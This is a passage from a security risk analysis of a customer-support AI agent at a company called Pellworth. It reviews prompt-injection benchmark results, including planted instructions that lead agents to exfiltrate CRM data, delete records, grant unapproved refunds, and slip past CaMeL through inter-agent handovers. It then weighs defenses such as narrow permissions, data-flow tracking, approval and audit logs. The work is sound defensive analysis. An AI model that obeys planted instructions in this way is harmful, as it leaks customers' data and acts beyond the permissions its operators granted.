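Pellworth can work out the number of records from its inventory. Researchers have measured success rates, though only in simulated companies. The number of attempts is the hardest to estimate.

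### Attacks on simulated CRM systems

The most detailed success rates for an agent like Pellworth's come from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, published in May 2026. DTap includes working replicas of more than 50 systems, including Salesforce, Gmail and Slack. It has 2,806 ordinary tasks, which test whether each agent can do useful work, and 3,876 attacks. In 1,998 of the attacks, the user asks for something harmless while an outsider hides an instruction in material the agent reads or in one of its tools. In the other 1,878, the user is the attacker. A program scores each run by checking the simulated system for the result, such as customer data in the attacker's mailbox, whereas CRMArena-Pro relied on a language model's judgement.

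The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the attacker achieves the goal. According to the researchers' summary, even the most robust agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a rate of about 25%. The highest overall rate was 59.6%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro when the user was the attacker. But the full results include lower rates, such as 17.7% for GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw agent framework against hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, which is missing from the overall results, did much better than Sonnet 4.5 in the CRM tests.

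Those tests cover nine kinds of harm. The table shows the three closest to Pellworth's objectives, and personal data disclosure from DTap's separate customer-service tests. All rates are for hidden instructions. "Dangerous actions" include deleting records, exporting them in bulk and issuing refunds without approval.

| Model (framework) | CRM: exfiltration | CRM: dangerous actions | CRM: fraud | CRM: all nine kinds | Customer service: personal data |
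|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google ADK) | 92.5% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 69.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 77.5% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 66.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenClaw) | 75.0% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 50.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 67.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 40.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

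Every agent in the table except Opus 4.6 was worse at resisting exfiltration than its CRM average. The choice of model mattered most, but the framework also mattered, since GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own software.

A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that an agent is safe. The open model GPT-OSS-120B carried out only 9.3% of the hidden CRM instructions, but it also completed only 4.2% of the ordinary CRM tasks. It probably failed at many of the attacks because it was bad at CRM tasks in general.

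Pellworth should also look at how each attack reached the agent. Some of the hidden instructions were in tools or "skills" (packaged instructions that an agent loads). An outsider who can only write a ticket has no access to either. When the hidden instructions were only in places such as emails and records, the CRM attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 57.1% against GPT-5.2. With altered skills alone, the rates were 83.3% and 77.8%.

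### Adding a user to the conversation

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 35 tasks, once with the agent working alone and once with a simulated user. In the four CRM tasks, a support agent handles a case file that contains both shareable data and restricted data, such as a guarantor's passport details and home address. The agent comes under pressure to disclose too much, for example from a request for the "full package" made in a regulator's name.

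Agents leaked CRM data in 5.6% of trials when working alone and in 24.9% when GPT-4o mini played a user in the conversation. One likely reason is that a conversation gives the agent more chances to leak. Across all the tasks, the median run had one dialogue message when the agent worked alone and 11 when there was a user. A user can also repeat a request after a refusal, or add that a supervisor has approved it. However, Aleksandrov and colleagues don't attribute the whole increase to the user, because the second setting changed several things at once, including the length of the interaction and how the records could change during it.

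The choice of models also affects the measured success rate. Across all eight kinds of attack in the benchmark, the average rose from 26.9% to 41.1%. Without GPT-5 and its two smaller versions, which ran at their lowest reasoning setting, it would have risen from about 27% to about 33%.

Pellworth's customers can answer the agent's replies, so a test that sends one message and stops may give too low a rate.

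An agent may also refuse a request four times and agree the fifth time. To capture this, the benchmark uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent stays safe in all of k runs of the same task. If the agent was safe in c of n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent is safe in four runs out of five. Its pass^1 is 4/5, or 80%, and its pass^2 is 6/10, or 60%. Its pass^5 is zero, because one of the five runs failed. For the CRM tasks, Aleksandrov and colleagues report a pass^1 of 88.1% and a pass^5 of 74.3%. These figures come from nine of the models, without the GPT-5 family, so they aren't comparable with the 24.9%.

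### Figures from the model developers

A company choosing a model in late 2026 would probably pick one newer than those in either benchmark, and newer models resist planted text better. OpenAI reported on October 7 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so about 2.9% succeeded.

Anthropic's figures show the same pattern. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a 0.41% success rate on coding tasks for adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the defense, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection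 test it included.

The September card is less reassuring about another column of Pellworth's table. In agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Apparently, a model can get better at ignoring a stranger's hidden text without also getting better at refusing a dishonest user.

Pellworth can't treat 0.41% or 2.9% as its own agent's rate, because the first figure comes from coding and each developer chose its own attacks. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. Those tests could no longer reveal much, so OpenAI trained a stronger automated attacker. PromptArmor says its office-work benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services,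 but if it is right, that model would look perfectly safe on every other known benchmark.

### Why a test rate is not a field rate

DTap tested most of the agents in the table only with attacks that had already worked on a practice target, an agent running GPT-5.1. An automated attacker had up to ten attempts at each goal against that target. After a failure, another program examined what had happened and reported, for example, that the agent had never seen the planted text or had refused. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks unchanged against the other agents. An outsider who writes to Pellworth gets much less feedback, perhaps only an ordinary reply.

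Without this preparation, the attacks mostly fail. When the agents received the malicious CRM goals as plain requests, none of the exfiltration requests succeeded, and the average success rate across all nine kinds of harm was between 0% and 11.1%, depending on the agent. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as the agent's weakness, and nobody knows how skilled Pellworth's attackers will be.

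The test rate could also be too low, because the automated attacker practiced on GPT-5.1, while a determined attacker could practice on Pellworth's own agent, one ticket at a time. But Pellworth may have filters and limits that the simulated companies lacked, which would lower its real rate. The net effect of these differences is unpredictable. The benchmarks are good for comparing two models under the same attacks and for choosing high and low values for a calculation.

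### What companies report

Another approach is to survey security chiefs. In the Trellix survey covered by Pogorelec, 587 of the 600 respondents reported an insider incident in the past year. On average, they attributed 43% of their incidents to carelessness by employees and other trusted users, 29% to deliberate abuse by such users, and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

The survey is useful evidence of what security chiefs believe, and they still attribute most incidents to people. But it reports shares of incidents, which don't show how often incidents happen. A 28% share would be about three incidents at a company that had ten in a year, and 28 at one that had 100. The average also gives a company with two incidents as much weight as one with 200. Pellworth also needs to know whether an agent followed planted text or made a mistake, and the survey's three categories don't separate the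 two.

The respondents may not have known the causes either. In the same survey, 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. Trellix sells security software and benefits if AI looks like a large part of the problem, though the answers may still be accurate.

Documented cases are stronger evidence because someone can check them. The Drift theft and Halamish and Tokarev's collection are examples, but neither comes with a count of the companies that used similar software without an incident, so neither gives a yearly rate. The public record has no confirmed cases of theft through planted text.

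### A year of tickets at Pellworth

Pellworth has to assume a number of attempts and see how much the answer depends on it. At about 3,000 tickets a week, its agent reads 156,000 a year. If one ticket in 10,000 carries an attack, that is 15.6 attempts. At a success rate of 1%, Pellworth should expect

λ = 15.6 × 0.01 = 0.156 breaches a year.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year is

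1 − e^(−λ) = 1 − e^(−0.156) ≈ 14%.

At a success rate of 25%, roughly DTap's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the expected number is 3.9 and a breach is almost certain. The next table varies both assumptions and includes the 2.9% implied by OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol.

| Tickets carrying an attack | Attempts a year | Chance of a breach at 1% success | At 2.9% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.56 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
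| 1 in 10,000 | 15.6 | 14% | 36% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 156 | 79% | 99% | Over 99% |

The range is too wide for a forecast, but it shows what Pellworth would gain from better information. Searching last year's tickets for hidden instructions would give a minimum number of attempts. If the search found 100 attempts, Pellworth could drop the top two rows.

The number of records matters even more. An ordinary ticket reply can hold 200 contacts, so at a 1% success rate Pellworth would expect to lose 0.156 × 200, or about 31 contacts a year. If the attacker instead got the agent to email out the whole CRM system, the expected loss would be 0.156 × 400,000, or 62,400 contacts a year, which is 2,000 times as many.

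The worst case may overstate the email loss, because somebody might stop the agent partway. Trellix's respondents estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. At one contact a second, the agent could send 54,000 contacts in those 15 hours.

Averages also poorly describe what Pellworth would experience. At 1% success, it would have no breach in about six years out of seven, and it could lose all 400,000 in the remaining year. The 62,400 average is useful for comparing paths, but Pellworth should also ask whether it could survive the full loss.

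The same method works for paths that don't involve planted text. For example, we might guess that the agent puts the wrong customer's record in one reply in 10,000, and that a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting the service account's token.

| Path | Expected events a year | Contacts per event | Expected contacts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket, data leaves by email | 0.156 | 400,000 | 62,400 |
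| Stolen token | 0.01 | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Planted ticket, data leaves in a reply | 0.156 | 200 | 31 |
| Wrong customer's record in a reply | 15.6 | 1 | 16 |

The ranking can change with the assumptions. For example, planted text with an email exit ranks above the stolen token unless its success rate is below about 0.06%. The rate could be that low, because an instruction to send out 400,000 contacts is harder to pass off as part of a ticket than a request for one record. Token theft would then rank first, as it already does in the public record of actual losses.

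The last step is to estimate the loss in money. If informing and compensating a customer cost $5 per contact, the complete theft would cost $2 million and the theft of 200 contacts would cost $1,000. But a flat price per record doesn't work for every cell. A password that opens a customer's systems can be worth more than the entire contact list, while a fraud can cost much less. In one of DTap's customer-service tests, Gemini 3 Pro granted $325 in store credit, $225 above the limit, after someone had planted false manager approvals in a case note and an order record. At 3.9 such frauds a year, Pellworth would lose about $880 in credit above the limit.

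Average breach costs reported in the news are even less suitable. Cross attributes to IBM an average of $5.89 million per prompt-injection breach. If Pellworth multiplied that by 0.156, it would get about $919,000 a year whether the attacker took one contact or all of them, so limiting the agent's access would appear to save nothing.

### Repeated attempts and clean tests

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If 100 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

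1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The same arithmetic limits what Pellworth can learn from testing. Suppose 300 of its practice tickets contain hidden instructions and the agent ignores all of them. If the true success rate of such instructions were 1%, the agent would still ignore all 300 about 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). Pellworth could be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. At a 1% success rate and 15.6 attempts a year, the annual chance of a breach is still 14%.

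Smaller tests give weaker evidence. The exfiltration rates in DTap's CRM results are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used 40 attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of them, but an agent with a true exfiltration rate of 7% would also resist all 40 about one time in 18.

These calculations also assume that the test attacks resemble the real ones. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of a coding agent in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. If those 720 runs had been a random sample of the attacks the agent would face, they would have put the attack success rate below about 0.4%. One researcher's targeted attack then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small sample.

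Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can reword an attempt that failed, so the tenth may be better than the first, and can resend one that worked. Runs in DUMA-Bench weren't independent either. If every CRM run had independently had an 88.1% chance of staying safe, agents would have been safe in all five runs 0.881^5, or 53%, of the time, but the actual figure was 74.3%. Failures were therefore concentrated in particular combinations of model and task, where an agent that failed once was likely to fail again.

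Clustering changes the risk even if the average stays at 1%. In an extreme case, one attack text in 100 always works on Pellworth's agent and the other 99 never do. Someone who sends a single text 100 times has a 1% chance of success instead of 63%, but if the text works, it works all 100 times. Someone who tries 100 unrelated texts still has about a 63% chance. Pellworth would have more years without a breach than the table implies, but the years with a breach would be much worse.

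Tests have the same problem. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful test attacks may consist of one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. If Pellworth's 300 practice tickets were all rewordings of one trick, they would be closer to one test than to 300. Pellworth should therefore count the different methods it has tried rather than the tickets.

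## Choosing controls

At a 1% success rate, Pellworth could lose an average of 62,400 contacts a year to planted tickets. The company can reduce that loss by making attacks fail more often or by limiting what each successful attack obtains. A limit on what the agent can open still works after the model has followed an attacker's instruction, whereas a filter works only if it detects the instruction. Pellworth should therefore start with the controls that depend least on the model behaving well.

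| Control | Planted text | Stolen credentials | Employee or customer | Agent's mistake | Agent's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Fewer exits | Blocks most bulk theft | No effect | Blocks email to private addresses | Blocks misaddressed email | Blocks leaks by email |
| Tracking where data came from | Blocks forbidden actions | No effect | Little effect within a person's own permissions | Blocks replies to the wrong reader | Blocks replies to the wrong reader |
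| Human approval | Works if the reviewer notices | No effect | Works if someone else reviews | Works if the reviewer notices | Works if the reviewer notices |
| Filters and model training | Lowers the success rate | No effect | Some refusals | Little effect | Uncertain |

### Narrowing the permissions

The agent needs one customer's records to answer a ticket, but its service account can open every customer's records. OpenAI warns security teams that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. Pellworth can decide which actions to authorize separately for each ticket.

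When a ticket arrives, ordinary software matches the sender's address to a customer account and issues a permission that covers only that account. The connectors check the permission on every request, and it expires when the ticket closes. Because the model does not choose the account, text in the ticket cannot change which account is chosen.

Suppose the account has 12 contacts. A successful attack now exposes 12 contacts instead of 400,000, although the model is as easy to deceive as before. With 15.6 attempts a year and a 1% success rate, the expected loss falls to

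15.6 × 0.01 × 12 ≈ 1.9 contacts a year.

To get the same result from a better filter alone, Pellworth would have to cut the success rate from one in 100 to about one in 3.3 million. Most attackers would not even get the 12 contacts, because a stranger whose address matches no account gets no records.

The account limit doesn't protect the 1.2 million internal documents, where an attacker would look for passwords. When handling tickets, the agent should search only a separate collection of help articles and policies that Pellworth would be willing to show any customer. In the chat window, it should search with the employee's own permissions. Support workers may open any customer's record, so the chat agent also needs a daily cap on records. With a cap of 100, the worker who is leaving for a competitor would need five days to collect the records of her 500 customers, which she could otherwise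 get in three answers.

Pellworth can also assign reading and sending to separate components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. At Pellworth, one component would read the ticket and draft the reply, and another, with no access to customer records, would post that text to the ticket's author. The split fails if the sending component is itself an agent that takes free-text instructions from the reader, because the reader can pass on a planted instruction. After its ServiceNow demonstration, AppOmni also advised companies to isolate agents' duties and supervise their execution.

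The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, and a fresh check for every request. In one of their scenarios, which is close to Pellworth's situation, a company lets an agent sort support tickets and checks its permissions only at startup. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can use the agent's old authorization to reach account-management functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

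Narrow permissions also have weaknesses. The software that issues them can grant access to any account, so its credential is the most valuable one to steal. It never passes the ticket's text to a language model, which protects it from prompt injection but not from an ordinary break-in. It also has to identify the sender correctly. Someone who takes over a customer's mailbox gets access to that customer's account, and the software may match a consultant who works for several customers to the wrong one.

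Complaints about missing records will soon alert staff to a limit that is too tight, but nobody will complain about one that is too loose. Pellworth should therefore test for this regularly by using the permission for one ticket to request another customer's record and confirming that the connector rejects the request.

### Closing the exits

Pellworth's agent meets all three conditions of Willison's test. It can't answer tickets without reading text from strangers, and it needs some private data, so the easiest condition to restrict is its ability to send data out.

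Pellworth can remove the ticket agent's email connector and let the agent reply only to the address on the ticket. Pellworth can also limit replies to plain text, with links only to a short list of its own pages, and stop the chat window from loading images and link previews. Even without the account limit, these changes reduce the largest loss per reply from 400,000 contacts to 200, the most a reply can hold.

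The list of permitted links should contain exact addresses instead of whole domains, because several published attacks sent data through a service on a trusted domain. The software also has to check each link against the list before looking up its address, since the lookup itself can carry data.

These restrictions don't stop a thief who queries the CRM system directly, or an instruction to change a billing address, which sends nothing out. A working restriction records each message it blocks, but a route out that Pellworth has overlooked produces no such record. Someone should therefore test every connector by trying to send out an invented customer record, and repeat the test whenever a connector changes.

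A stricter option is to keep untrusted text away from any model with useful tools. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. At Pellworth, a model without tools could read each ticket and choose one of 20 categories, such as "invoice question". Ordinary software would then fetch the information for that category from the sender's account. A planted instruction could put the ticket in the wrong category but could not start a search for passwords.

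This control makes the agent less flexible. If one ticket in five fits no category, staff will have to answer 600 a week themselves. Failures are fairly easy to notice, because a customer who asks about an invoice and gets password reset instructions will probably write back.

### CaMeL

Some companies want an agent that can handle requests nobody foresaw, so they can't use a fixed list. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from Google DeepMind, records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before the agent acts. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, in which one language model plans the work without seeing untrusted text and another reads that text but has no tools.

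*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from the DeepMind paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

1. **Plan.** The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language: find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
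2. **Run.** An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. **Extract.** The model without tools reads the notes and returns an address and a name.
4. **Tag.** The interpreter tags both values with their source and with who may read them. Anything derived from them inherits the tags.
5. **Check.** Before each use of a tool, a policy examines the tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a policy is a small function that returns either "allow" or "deny". If the address is not one the user already trusts, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user to approve it.

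An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the notes. But it can still make the extracting model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original proposal had this flaw, and CaMeL uses tags and policies to catch such substitutions.

In tests by other researchers, CaMeL provides strong security but completes far fewer tasks. Many of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack systems. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that enforcing CaMeL's policies halved the share of banking tasks it completed, to 37.5%, but that some attacks succeeded when the policies were off. Both papers present rival systems, so there was little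 reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

The most recent results are somewhat better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in teams of agents, with 949 attacks per model. Giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The paper tested CaMeL without data policies, so agents at a company that enforced them would probably complete fewer tasks.

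The attacks that still worked all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the database, another coordinates, and a messaging agent sends the summary. An instruction planted in the database has no effect on the database agent or the coordinator, because CaMeL treats it as data. But the coordinator then writes the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also sends an email to an outside address.

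Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. No attacks then succeeded, and the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average. A company that protects each agent but lets the agents exchange ordinary messages is therefore still open to attack through those messages.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES works on similar principles but lets the planning model look at untrusted text when it has to, in exchange for losing some freedom to act. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and

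readers(combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them. It can also read the contents itself, but all its later decisions then count as untrusted. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to yes-or-no answers, which severely limits how a hidden instruction can influence the plan.

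Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES applies one or both of these rules:

- **Trust rule:** the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.
- **Reader rule:** the agent may send data d to a group of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(d), meaning that every recipient is entitled to read it.

In the AgentDojo tests, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o. Hiding text in variables reduced that to 21, and enforcing the rules reduced it to zero. The rules also stopped every attack on an agent that didn't hide anything, but that agent completed fewer tasks in three of the four areas:

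| Tasks completed without an attack | Unprotected | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four areas fell from 84% to 50%. Some of that loss is due to the model, since switching from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o1 raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. But a better model can't recover all of it, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule is meant to prevent.

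### Fitting these designs to a support agent

The reader rule would help Pellworth with mistakes as well as attacks. The second Maria Lopez's record would list only Pellworth's staff and her own firm as readers, so the software would block a reply to the first Maria Lopez that quoted it. A later Microsoft paper, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), describes a version that lets data go out if either rule is satisfied. That version could let this mistake through, because the mistake can happen without untrusted text causing it. Pellworth should therefore apply the reader rule to every reply.

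Both designs assume that the person making the request is trustworthy, which Pellworth can't assume when a stranger submits a ticket. If Pellworth gave the ticket to the planning model as the user's request, a planted instruction would become part of the plan. Pellworth would have to write its own plan for each type of ticket and treat the ticket as data. For routine tickets, this is close to the fixed categories described earlier, with labels added.

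Data tracking does not prevent several kinds of harm. A hidden instruction can still make a summary false without breaking a rule. Someone with a stolen token bypasses the system entirely. An employee can still misuse data she is entitled to see. The tracking software can also have bugs. For example, *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL retries a failed plan outside the part of its software that checks policies, so some information from the failed attempt loses its tags.

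There is also evidence that these designs do not work everywhere. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent, another permission system, to agents that work by typing commands into a computer's shell. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks across five models, and Progent cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with data. These results apply only to those adaptations. A likely explanation is that a single shell command can read, change and send data, so a policy cannot easily allow one of these actions while blocking another. Pellworth's connectors each do a few known things, so they suit these controls better.

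*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) estimates that reviewing ten emails can take more than ten seconds, and that reusing known plans and replacing some model calls with ordinary code can cut the time by up to half. This delay matters less for tickets than for live chat, because a customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice it.

Pellworth would see blocked replies when labels are too strict, but it would have to check a sample of labels by hand to find those that are too loose, because they produce no visible sign.

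### Human approval

If an employee spent 30 seconds approving each of the 3,000 weekly replies, the work would take 25 hours a week, and replies written at night would wait until morning. But the employee might notice a wrong record, an odd decision by the agent or the effects of a planted instruction. Approval does not protect against stolen credentials or an employee who approves her own request.

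The bigger problem is that reviewers may not pay close attention. Kolluri and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see constant requests begin approving them without much thought. Willison points out that careful people are vulnerable too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. There is little evidence on how often reviewers of agents' actions miss an attack. Kolluri and colleagues assume that reviewers would stop every attack, so their results show how much approval work a design requires but not how well people do it.

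Data tracking can reduce that work because the software needs approval only for actions that break a rule. In AgentDojo tests, this cut the number of approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 at similar completion rates. If Pellworth saw the same reduction, its 25 hours would fall to between 10 and 17. Users could also approve a source instead of each action. An email containing ten tasks would then need one approval instead of ten, but a careless approval would authorize all ten.

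The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people approve actions where errors could do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They also say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Both recommendations are sensible, but their suggestion that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions is weaker, because copies of one model may all miss the same attack.

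A failing approval step is hard to distinguish from a working one because reviewers approve nearly every request in both cases. Review times of two or three seconds are one sign that the step is failing. Pellworth can also add a few replies with deliberate errors to the queue each week and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Filters and model training

Input filters and model training can each stop many attacks without reducing the agent's permissions, but neither guarantees protection. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which attacks got past more than a dozen such defenses. Attacks that adapt to a defense succeed much more often than the fixed attacks in most benchmarks.

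Willison argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks gets "a failing grade" in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The argument holds for an agent that can send out the whole CRM system, but a 99% filter may be adequate for an agent limited to 12 contacts, which is another reason to narrow the permissions first.

Training is more important than its place at the end of this list suggests. In *INFUSE*, the only added defense that measurably improved security was one in the model. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, while GPT-4.1 followed 36.1% of them. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5.

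In *A2AS*, Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) object that security training is expensive, needs regular repetition, and isn't available to companies that use someone else's model. Pellworth can't retrain such a model, but it benefits from any security training the developer has done and can choose a model that resists attacks well. Filters and models give no warning when they miss an attack, so Pellworth has to rely on its own repeated tests. The national agencies likewise say that filters and other input checks can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

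### Accepting the remaining risk

No set of controls brings the risk to zero, so somebody has to decide when to stop adding them. Pellworth can compare the cost of another control with the loss it would prevent. At a 1% success rate and $5 per contact, the planted-ticket path looks like this:

| Controls in place | Contacts per breach | Expected contacts a year | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
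| None | 400,000 | 62,400 | $312,000 |
| Replies only to the ticket's author | 200 | 31 | $156 |
| The same, with one account per ticket | 12 | 1.9 | $9 |

Having reviewers approve every reply at $30 an hour would cost $39,000 a year. With no other controls in place, this would be worth the cost even if reviewers caught only a quarter of the breaches. But once the agent can open only one account, approval would cost over 4,000 times the contact loss it could prevent. Even at a 25% attack success rate, the expected loss would be about $234 a year.

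Other cells in Pellworth's table need separate treatment. Approval is worth keeping for billing address changes, because someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox could still ask the agent to make one, and a single diverted invoice might cost more than years of lost contacts. The volume is also low. If 60 tickets a week request such a change, checking each one by phone for two minutes takes two hours.

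Besides the expected cost, Pellworth should consider the worst single incident, whether the damage could be reversed, and how wrong its estimates could be before it should choose different controls. Theft of the credential used to issue permissions would still expose all 400,000 contacts, a $2 million loss. If Pellworth couldn't survive that loss, it shouldn't accept the risk, however small the expected cost.

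The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. The agent's developers shouldn't sign off on its risks, since they would be judging their own work, and the security team usually doesn't control the budget that would cover the loss. At Pellworth, the person accountable for the agent could sign off on losses up to an agreed amount, say $100,000, and the chief executive on anything larger. The signed record should name the harm, the estimate, the controls it depends on and a review date. If the agent gets a new connector, model or type of task, the approval should be suspended until someone has repeated the analysis.

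The agencies also refer companies to Zero Trust Architecture and the AI Risk Management Framework, both from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Zero Trust Architecture supports checking every request instead of trusting software already inside the network. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than many companies will want. Taken literally, this advice would exclude an agent that reads customer records, even one account at a time. If Pellworth goes ahead, whoever approves the deployment should record that it departed from this advice and why. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, so Pellworth could begin with invoice questions during office hours and add night work only after the limits have worked.

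## Detecting misuse and responding to it

The limits on Pellworth's agent reduce what an attacker can take, but they don't detect attacks. For that, the company needs records of what the agent did and a way to pick out the few that may indicate an attack.

### What to record

When the agent opens a customer's record, the CRM system logs the service account, the contact's number and the time. It would log the same line if the agent were following an instruction planted in someone else's ticket, or if a thief were using the agent's token. Pellworth can distinguish these cases only with a second record, kept by the software around the model. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends capturing this record there because that software handles every prompt before the model receives it and every tool request before it runs.

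A complete record for an ordinary ticket might look like this:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | Ticket 48213, from an address that matches customer account 5512; no employee involved |
| What did the agent read? | The ticket, one contact and two help articles, with the version of each |
| Which tools did it use, and as whom? | CRM lookup and ticket reply, on the service account, with a permission for account 5512 only |
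| Why did the software allow it? | The rule that applied, its version and any human approval |
| What came back? | The contact's plan, discount and renewal date |
| Where did the data go? | A reply to the ticket's author at 2:15 a.m. |

Someone using a stolen agent token would create entries in the CRM log that have no match in the agent's own log. Comparing the two logs every few minutes is therefore a good way to detect a stolen token.

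The row about permission is easy to leave out. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* (Goli, 2026) argues that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's reasoning, should make and record each decision to allow an action. The record should also show when a blocked request led the agent to try another route.

Existing agent logs often fall short of this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers ran saved agent logs through a program that checks the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could not check a rule such as "approval must come before the refund". A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), found that systems often record sources or tool calls but rarely link them into a complete chain. It also found no established guarantee that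 anyone would notice tampering.

Pellworth should copy its records to storage that the agent's service account cannot change. It shouldn't rely on the model provider's copy. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps its copy for 30 days by default, and under some contracts the provider keeps none. Pellworth's own copy would need little storage, about 16 gigabytes for a year's 156,000 tickets at 100 kilobytes each.

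### Wrong names and missing entries

The identity vendor Auth0 points out that when an agent uses an employee's delegated access, the log may record only the employee's name. Pellworth might then question a support worker about records she never opened. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes an audit log that avoids this by separating agents' actions from people's and identifying the user who authorized the agent.

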